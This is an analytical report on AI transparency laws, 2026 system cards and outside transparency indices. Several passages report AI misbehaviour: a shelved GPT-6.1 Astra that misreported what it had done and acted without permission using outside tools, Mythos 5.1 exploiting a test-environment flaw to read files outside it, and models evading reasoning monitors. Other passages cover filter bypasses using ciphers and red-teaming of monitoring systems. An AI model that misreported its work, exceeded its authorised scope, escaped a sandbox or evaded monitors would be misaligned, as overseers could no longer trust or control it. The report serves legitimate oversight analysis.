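Charnock and colleagues think developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" in their reports on internal models. They argue that a published framework creates a written record, which regulators and others can use against a developer whose safety claims later prove false or incomplete. But they concede that outsiders can hardly confirm a report without access to the models and the systems around them, and that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check.

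The concession weakens the argument considerably, because a written record deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the contradiction. Suppose Linnet's provider could earn $50 million by releasing a model a month early, but would have to play down one alarming test to do so. If it had a one in five chance of getting caught and paying a single maximum fine, the expected fine would be $200,000, too little to deter it by itself.

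Other consequences might deter a company from lying. Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he challenges, which would entirely change the financial calculation. Employees who assess these risks can report a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation, though the legislature removed contractors from that protection. A company caught lying would also lose the trust of customers and officials. Companies therefore seem to have "weak incentives" to tell an outright lie that dozens of employees would recognise.

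The incentive to avoid finding bad news is probably stronger. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to disclose may discourage developers from looking too closely at their own practices. A developer that never ran a test that would have produced alarming results can write a reassuring summary in good faith, and the state would have to show that failing to run the test was unreasonable.

Outside access helps with both problems. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have reported any that it didn't know about. Charnock and colleagues also note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. The companies did this voluntarily, and SB 53 would not have required it. Singer,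 Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity, which is where the "verify" half of the law is weakest.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish a framework and submit confidential quarterly summaries on internal use. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days in most cases. The maximum penalty under the RAISE Act rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

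Illinois followed in mid-2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, except that Illinois also requires large developers to undergo independent audits. California dropped this provision. The audits concern catastrophic risk, not errors such as made-up court rulings. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. If they do, the Illinois audits could end up covering the models that Californians use.

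Colorado's AI Act of 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers would have had to give their business customers a statement of the "reasonably foreseeable uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses" of such a system. They would also have had to document its known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, how they had evaluated it, and what they had done to reduce the risk of discrimination. The Attorney General could have demanded these documents.

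For the hiring tool built on Linnet, this would have produced something close to the five headings at the start: purpose, capabilities, limitations, misuse and mitigation. The wording required developers to disclose foreseeable uses but only *known* harmful ones, the same weakness as in Microsoft's proposal for the EU.

Colorado's legislature postponed the start of this duty from February to June 2026, then in May replaced the law with a narrower one before the duty took effect. The new law, due to apply from January 2027, keeps a reduced duty to document systems for customers.

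| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Misuse and limitations covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks | No compulsory audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Due to apply from January 2027 | Catastrophic risks | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted in mid-2026 | Catastrophic risks | Compulsory independent audit |
| Colorado, 2024 AI Act | Replaced before it took effect | Known harmful uses and foreseeable limitations of high-risk systems | Attorney General could request documents |

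### The federal government's objections and its own accord

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI but has not so far overridden their frontier laws. In November 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and other state attorneys general opposed a proposed clause in the annual defence bill that would have overridden state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the clause out. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. KPMG (2026) warns that some of these laws may be overturned as a result. But an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, and neither Congress nor a court appears to have overridden SB 53.

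SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least equivalent to the state's. The industry is less hostile to state laws than the executive order might suggest. MultiState reports that OpenAI endorses the three state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks, despite the opposition in Washington.

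In the autumn of 2026 the White House produced its own voluntary scheme. Duball reported in early October that companies were starting work on adopting it (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September (Arnold & Porter, November 2026, *What's In A Name?*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

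The accord goes further than SB 53 by requiring an outside auditor. It also goes further than the voluntary pledges of 2023, which provided no check on the finished reports. But companies must hire their auditors a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. Until then, auditors may have little more to audit against than each company's own promises.

### The free-speech objection

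The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel or restrict speech, including speech by companies. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), American courts have allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's products or services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts apply a much stricter test to rules that compel a company to give an opinion.

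Unlike a model's release date, a forecast of how people might misuse the model is partly a matter of judgment, and two California cases show why that could matter. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California later settled and gave up enforcing those provisions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court upheld an order blocking a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. The judges objected that the state was making companies give opinions about how harmful speech is.

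A developer could argue that SB 53 does the same by making it summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. California has a good reply, because the law concerns risks of mass deaths and huge property losses, not exposure to offensive opinions. Developers also choose their own thresholds and words, and describe assessments they carried out under their own frameworks. A law that required a long list of foreseeable misuses, including political disinformation, would be easier to challenge.

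No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 on this ground. The closest case concerns another California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. In April xAI also sued over Colorado's original AI Act, partly on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department intervened on the company's side. Colorado then replaced that act.

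### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Developers also object that a detailed account of risks can guide people who want to exploit them. Charnock and colleagues accept that this is a real problem for internal models. Published details of a monitoring system could help a hostile person, or even a misaligned model, evade it. Rivals might also hurry if they learned that a company had shifted much of its computing power to internal research.

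They reply first that not all safety information is equally dangerous. An explanation of how a developer trains its model to behave well seldom exposes a specific weakness, but the design of a filter may. The developer can therefore publish the explanation, describe the filter in general terms, and send the details to regulators or trusted testers through secure channels. It can also delay publishing some commercially sensitive details until they matter less.

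There is evidence that private sharing can strengthen safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to versions of their filters that the public could not use. The testers found several ways to get past the filters, such as disguising requests with ciphers, and the companies used the findings to improve them.

This reply depends on somebody outside the company receiving the private version. Under SB 53, the developer must keep the unredacted text of a transparency report for five years but does not have to send it to the state. An official who doubts a redaction would have to use other powers to demand the missing passage, as Bonta did when he subpoenaed OpenAI.

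## A 2026 system card read against these duties

Large developers already publish far more than California requires. A company could cover the state's required items in a few pages, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long.

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser restrictions, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted people and organisations. The company released version 5.2 of both on 9 November with a new system card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the card's biological results at length and finds its account of training almost unchanged. The closest equivalent from OpenAI is its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6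 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the preceding model.

### Purpose, capabilities, limitations, misuse and mitigation

Both companies state their models' purpose in very broad terms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Anthropic designed the models "to tackle the most daunting technical challenges". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for "your hardest projects". Neither phrase rules out any use. The introduction to Anthropic's September card doesn't list intended uses, and it refers readers to the company's Usage Policy for prohibited and high-risk uses. A firm that wanted to build a hiring tool on Fable would have to check that policy to find out whether this is allowed.

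Anthropic is most specific about capabilities. The September card has forty pages of results on programming, mathematics, long documents, office work, law, health care and languages other than English. On tests of programming agents, for example, the model matches or beats Fable 5 at about half the cost per task. Such scores help a customer choose between models, but they seldom show which part of a job a model will get wrong.

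The card's statements about limitations are frank but scattered. The model produces only text, its knowledge ends in June 2026, and the quality of its answers varies by language. When it must answer factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. It is also more likely than recent Claude models to state a falsehood that seems to do little harm when a system prompt instructs it to. A law firm would find it useful to know that the model guesses more than its predecessor, but it would still have to test whether those guesses include court rulings.

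The parts on misuse cover child safety, self-harm, elections, malicious programming and influence campaigns as well as weapons. Anthropic calls the overall results mixed, and reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models. Neither California's list nor the EU's documentation form would have required Anthropic to publish these results. The table of contents has no section on how customers have tried to misuse earlier versions, though figures on such attempts would show whether the company is testing for the common abuses.

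In the influence campaign test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished, and because its targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to distrust the test, but they don't show that the model is below the tier. Given the same result, a more cautious company might have treated the tier as reached until it had a better test.

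The card distinguishes the model's own behavior from the mitigations added by the product. Safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot, improved how the model handled harmful requests. A company that builds its own product on the model writes its own system prompt, so it can't count on the same improvement. OpenAI likewise tests its models on difficult requests without the filters used in its products, which gives other companies a better idea of what they are buying.

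### How much room everyday errors get

The table of contents of Anthropic's September card gives a rough measure of where the company put its effort.

| Subject | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Alignment, or whether the model behaves as people intend | 49 |
| of which honesty and factual errors | 5 |
| Capabilities in everyday and professional work | 40 |
| Catastrophic risks under the company's own policy | 31 |
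| of which biological and chemical weapons | 16 |
| Harmful requests and misuse of agents | 31 |
| The model's own welfare | 27 |
| Cyberattack | 14 |

The chapters on catastrophic risk and cyberattack take up 45 pages, nine times as many as the section on honesty and factual errors. Page counts are a crude measure, since a score of 80 per cent in the capabilities chapter also implies a failure rate of 20 per cent. A disputed judgment about weapons can also reasonably take more pages than the fact that a chatbot makes mistakes. But a single page listing the ten errors Anthropic's staff see most often would be more useful to a downstream company, and the table of contents shows no such list.

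Anthropic seems to describe weaknesses most fully where they are evidence of safety. The section on whether the model could automate AI research covers the "qualitative shortcomings" of Mythos 5.1 relative to human researchers. In the biological part of the 5.2 card, Anthropic says the model cites literature that is only superficially relevant and overrates the novelty of small changes to existing work. This warning appears in a chapter about weapons, although a drug company planning to use the model for research would also want to know it.

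Published figures on ordinary performance can also be wrong. On 22 September OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the original test incorrectly. The wrong figures had been public for 19 days. OpenAI recorded the change in a log at the top of the card, which is good practice. But a hospital that had saved the first version would see the correction only if it checked the card again.

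### Biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, and Mowshowitz agrees.

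The conclusion rests largely on trials with human experts. Participants in the Mythos 5.2 trials worked with the model for up to 16 hours on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Both were presumably harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results produced with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report in any trial has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

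The model let experts do in 16 hours what would otherwise have taken them 120, assuming eight-hour working days. That is a large gain for anyone who already knows which plan is worth pursuing. Anthropic argues that the model stays below CB-2 because it can't supply that judgment, and almost all the numerical support for this argument in these results comes from the feasibility score.

Models passed human experts some time ago on questions about practical virology. An online digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, *Section 2*, reports that the model scored 57.4 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test and the experts 22.1 per cent. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, reports about 61 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 21.6 per cent for the experts. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score,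 so the result measures what the model knows rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities, below its top level of Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The new tests in its system card resemble research more than a quiz, and Turner (2026) quotes them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. In another, it develops methods for computational biology, and graders score their novelty and accuracy separately. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms.

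Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Life scientists who pass its verification programme can use Mythos, with fewer restrictions. OpenAI puts filters around its model and also trains the model to refuse, and SecureBio measured each layer. On a test about getting past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, every version with the full production safeguards refused all requests. With the filters off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without filters. The model's own refusals matter because some trusted customers may get it with the filters off.

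The evaluator found a weakness and the developer repaired it before release, which is about the best result one can hope for from an outside test. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and got the near-final versions on 6 November. It submitted its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The schedule was tight, with 15 weekdays from first access to final report, while the EU's safety chapter treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

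### The biological evidence graded with STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for such tests in *STREAM*, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It lists what a developer should publish about chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can judge how good they were. The criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which dangerous ability the test measures, and which result would show that the model has it or lacks it.
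- **Test construction:** how many tasks there are, who wrote them and how graders score the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on and how they tried to bring out its full ability.
- **Model performance:** the scores, with the number of runs and the uncertainty.
- **Baseline performance:** how people do on the same tasks, and who those people were.
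- **Interpretation of results:** what the developer concluded and how the results led to that conclusion.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for sets of test questions, so it fits trials with human experts less closely. Even so, Anthropic meets at least two of the criteria. It states throughout the September card whether it tested Fable or Mythos, and Mythos 5.1 is the version that reflects the model's underlying abilities. It also explains its interpretation, so a biologist who disagrees can say which step is wrong. In the passages of the 5.2 card that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic calls the model highly capable at reviewing literature and computational analysis, but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details matter.

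OpenAI describes test construction well, at least for its test of predicting experimental results. It says the test uses 21 results from seven academics, who ran the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and have not yet made the results public. A reader can therefore tell that the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers and that the sample is small.

Anthropic appears not to meet the criterion of stating which result would settle the matter. Mowshowitz agrees with the company's verdict but asks what higher score would have crossed the threshold. If a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is safe, readers need to know whether a 5 would be. Without an answer, Anthropic could raise the threshold slightly with each new model, and no outsider could show that it had.

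The human baseline is also weak. Graders estimated the 15 working days, and the 27 participants who said they needed the model were giving an opinion. Neither figure comes from a second group of experts who tried the same task without the model. It would help to know what feasibility score such a group would get with plenty of time. A score of 3 is reassuring if good experts usually get 8, but if they also get 3, the graders are strict or the task is very hard, and readers can learn little about the model from the score.

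STREAM grades how fully a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are. A developer can state exactly how many experts it consulted and still have consulted too few. In a review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR objects that Anthropic's human evaluations may involve fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. If one expert in five would recognise a dangerous contribution from the model, three experts would all miss it about half the time, and ten would all miss it about 11 per cent of the time.

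Even with a perfect score on STREAM, a system card would leave readers unable to check some things. They can't read the participants' reports or re-mark them. The teams in the Mythos 5.2 trials also had significant trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic says was not necessarily the model's fault. If the software was to blame, some of the low scores may reflect poor tools, and a well-funded group could build better ones. Anthropic could publish more about those problems. It has good reason not to publish the reports, so only a regulator or an evaluator with access can give a second opinion on them.

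### Cyberattack

On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had reached this conclusion only the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security rules. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The two GPT-6.2 models have the same rating.

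In the executive summary of its September card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have stronger cyber capabilities than any model it had released before, but it names no cyber threshold. The comparison is informative, but readers can't use it to check whether Anthropic followed its own rules, because it doesn't determine which safeguards the new models need.

Both companies use two of the same tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the first and 42.4 per cent on the second, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A perfect score only shows that the test has become too easy. Anthropic also uses OSS-Fuzz and a test based on the Firefox browser, and reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost every test. In their summaries, both companies compare the new model with their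 own earlier models, not with people. A hospital's security staff would learn more from METR's example tier, which is set by the hours an expert would need, than from a score of 42.4 per cent.

The two companies limit access in similar ways. OpenAI initially gave advanced cyber functions only to a group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Anthropic blocks risky requests in Fable and lets security teams apply for broader access. It lets every Fable 5.1 user look for vulnerabilities in source code, presumably because this helps defenders repair their own programs. Anthropic also admits that its filters block some harmless work, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Security firms that use the model every day will find this one of the card's more useful disclosures.

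The companies measure the strength of their safeguards differently. Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", or way round the safeguards, for Fable 5.1. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly people searched, which the card covers in sections on internal and external testing. OpenAI gives a refusal rate for the model without its filters, so the figure covers only one layer of protection. In tests with prompts that other AI models had written to get past earlier GPT models, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI points out that older models were bound to score lower on prompts designed to defeat them. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training, so practice against the same attacker doesn't fully explain the result.

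OpenAI also runs a test in which the attacker may try repeatedly and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Other developers should adopt this test because it accounts for criminals who keep trying, which the figure of 3 in 100 reported by Linnet's provider did not.

Both companies declare some remaining risk, including risk from the models' own behaviour. OpenAI warns that models of this class might evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers instruct them to try. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber tests. An outside partner also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Both companies still released their models and published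 their reasons. Anthropic evidently found a "low" risk acceptable, but a reader cannot tell how much higher the estimate would have had to be for the company to delay the release.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model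 After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The next version did worse at this. Customers should therefore not assume that a strength declared for one model carries over to its successor, even when the two have nearly the same name.

No rule discussed so far clearly required OpenAI to tell the public any of this. In the EU, the documentation form and the Model Report are due only at release. If the Commission is right that the duties on systemic risk already apply during training, the AI Office could ask for the results of the failed tests, but the answer would be confidential. California's transparency report does not cover unreleased models either. If OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, its confidential summaries to the state would have to cover any assessment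 of catastrophic risk from that use, but they might well leave out a problem such as a model exaggerating how much work it has done.

Companies sometimes disclose such things voluntarily. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra's hacking abilities almost four weeks before it released the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, and other headings refer to a "Model 2", apparently a model that Anthropic chose not to name.

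There is a good case for extending these duties to shelved models, which can still do harm if somebody steals them or the company keeps using them for its own work. But a duty to publish every failed test would punish a company for testing thoroughly and rightly deciding not to release a model. A short confidential notice to the regulator would avoid most of that problem. It could state which tests the model failed, by how much, and whether anyone still uses it. Officials could then compare a result bad enough to stop a release with the results of the next model that the company considers safe.

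## Published documentation graded by outside researchers

Researchers have scored many providers' documents on the same questions to find out what companies usually disclose. Nearly every company publishes results on what its model does well. Far fewer publish risk tests, and only a handful report whether their safeguards work.

### Ten providers and a draft law

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) scored ten providers and their main models in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, published one day after the European Parliament adopted its draft of the Act in June 2023. They found 22 requirements in the draft and kept the 12 that outsiders could assess from public information. A provider could earn up to 4 points on each, or 48 in all.

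Two of the twelve requirements cover most of what Linnet's provider would write under the five headings. The table pairs the rules in Stanford's *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* with invented statements about Linnet.

| Requirement | Points | What earns them | What Linnet's provider might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations | 0 | No description | Nothing |
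| | 1 | A very generic description | Linnet is a powerful assistant that can make mistakes. |
| | 2–3 | Some discussion of specific capabilities and limitations | Linnet summarises contracts well but sometimes invents court rulings. |
| | 4 | Detailed discussion based on tests or specific examples | In our test Linnet cited 400 rulings and invented 31 of them, mostly from small countries. |
| Risks and mitigations | +1 | A list of risks | Fraudsters will ask Linnet for scam e-mails. |
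| | +1 | A list of mitigations | We trained Linnet to refuse such requests. |
| | +1 | How far the mitigations reduce the risk | Of 500 requests, 460 produced a usable e-mail before this training and 40 did afterwards. |
| | +1 | Why the provider cannot mitigate the remaining risks | The other 40 requests looked like ordinary business letters. |

Like STREAM, the scale for risks and mitigations measures what a provider discloses, not how well its safeguards work. If 420 requests had still produced a usable e-mail after the training, Linnet's provider would have earned the same point for reporting that.

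BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, came first with 36 points. Tech Brew's *Stanford* (2023) reports 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Luminous, from the German company Aleph Alpha, came last with 5, just behind Anthropic with 7, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023).

Many providers listed risks, but relatively few disclosed how they mitigated them or whether the mitigations worked. None explained why it could not mitigate the remaining risks, so none can have scored more than 3 on that scale. Kevin Klyman, a co-author, told Axios that because providers often don't disclose how well their mitigations work, "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are".

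All twelve requirements count equally toward the total, so a provider could earn as many points for describing its practices in each EU country as for everything it wrote about risks and mitigations. It could say nothing about limitations or risks and still score 40 out of 48. Open models did well mainly on data and computing power, where EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX earned 19 of 20 points. Closed models did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 earned 11 of 12.

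Bommasani and colleagues cautioned that their reading of the draft was not a genuine legal interpretation, and the final Act dropped much of what they scored. They also argued that companies could do far better. Taking the higher of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives a total of 42. A single company might not be able to reach that total, because a developer that gives its model away has little control over how people deploy it.

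### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In October 2023 Stanford researchers and colleagues elsewhere launched a broader test, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, and there appears to be no 2026 edition yet. The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 what happens once people use it.

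In the spring of 2025, the team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers and an AI agent each searched public documents. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on 8. A firm that wants to build a hiring tool will probably overlook more than these specialists, who spent weeks on the search.

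Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies then had a week to respond to their initial scores. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final figure. This stage corrects mistakes and makes new information public, because the team publishes the reports. But it also makes a company's score depend partly on how much effort it puts into the exercise. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the other six averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think the gap exists partly because companies that decline to write a report are less open anyway.

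IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, followed with 72 and 66. The best-known developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. Mistral scored 18, and Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41. Much of that fall may come from changes in the assessment, because the team introduced 55 new indicators, left only nine unchanged and added companies it had not scored before. Companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, which is better evidence of growing secrecy. In 2024 OpenAI pointed to a description of how its reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage policies, with warnings, suspensions and bans. In 2025 it disclosed little more about enforcement for its o3 model than that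 the model can refuse to generate an image. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies also became less willing to take part, with 74 per cent of those contacted agreeing to write a report in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025.

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, counting xAI's partial signature, scored 11 points higher on average than those that did not, but the difference shrinks to about 4 points without IBM. This is weak evidence that the Code makes companies more open. The Code appeared midway through Wan and colleagues' work, and they believe it had not yet affected the scores.

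### From capabilities to safeguards

The totals are less useful here than the individual indicators, which show where companies stop answering.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
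| The mitigations it added in training | 8 |
| Which mitigation addresses which risk | 5 |
| How well the mitigations work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of mitigations | 0 |

Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their mitigations work. Klyman's 2023 complaint therefore still applied to most of the industry two years later. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell the model, whereas publishing a risk might help an injured customer sue. That explanation fits the numbers, although smaller companies may simply have run fewer risk tests.

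The table has no row for limitations. Earlier editions of the Index had a separate group of indicators for them, but the 2025 edition merged limitations and trustworthiness into risks. Linnet's provider could therefore probably earn the point for listing risks by naming cyberattacks and bias, without mentioning that Linnet invents court rulings. This change makes the Index less useful to customers, who meet ordinary errors far more often than cyberattacks.

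Companies score best on their rules for users. All 13 published rules on who may use their models and for what. Three further indicators cover how the company enforces its policy, how often it does so and whether the rules differ between regions. The companies together earned 19 of a possible 39 points on these. Only Anthropic earned all three points and only Meta earned none. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI published rules for users but scored nothing on the seven indicators about monitoring after release, including one on whether the company discloses cases of misuse.

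More recent gradings also find wide differences between developers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes a review of 39 models' documentation against 21 questions drawn from the AI Act. The average score was 26.9 out of 42. The Swiss model Apertus 70B, whose developers designed it with the Act in mind, came first with 38. This suggests that a legal standard can improve documentation when developers plan for it from the start. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports experts' grades for safety practices as well as openness. Anthropic came first, partly for its transparency. Mistral came last, although it has signed the EU's Code, and xAI and DeepSeek also failed.

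### Cards for models that anyone can download

A company that runs its own model can close a fraudster's account or repair a filter. It loses that control over an open-weight model because anyone can download the model's parameters, or weights, so the documentation released with the model matters more. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

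Almost all of the models (498) had a model card, 425 had a licence and 376 had some safety information, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. The figure for safety information is probably too high, because Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related keywords, and many cards contain only a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content". Words about information security appeared in 288 cards and words about harmful bias in 183. The thoroughness of a card varied considerably with the developer but had almost no relation to the number of downloads, so demand from users has evidently not forced developers to write better cards.

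Chae and colleagues consider these cards insufficient for two main reasons. The warnings seldom include what the developer tested, how the model failed or what an attacker had to do to make it fail, and the cards rarely disclose which other models shaped the one they describe. Suppose a firm trains an open model called Siskin on thousands of Linnet's answers. Like Linnet, Siskin may then refuse scam requests in English but not in Estonian. A bank that downloads Siskin has no reason to look for this weakness if Siskin's card doesn't mention Linnet.

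A model card cannot forbid any use of a model, so developers add use policies, which often have little legal force. American courts have been sceptical of terms that users see only as a link. Many developers also release their models under standard open-source licences, which give everyone broad rights to use the model for any purpose. If a separate web page forbids fraud, a court may well follow the licence instead.

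Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19 per cent of the sample, have this problem. Most carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Alibaba publishes a usage policy that neither the cards nor the licences mention. Chae and colleagues therefore did not count the policy. Counting it would have raised the share of models with a usage policy from 21 to 40 per cent. Wan and colleagues gave Alibaba credit for publishing its permitted and prohibited uses. Both decisions are defensible, because the Index measures whether the information is public, while Chae and colleagues measure whether it reaches the person who downloads the model.

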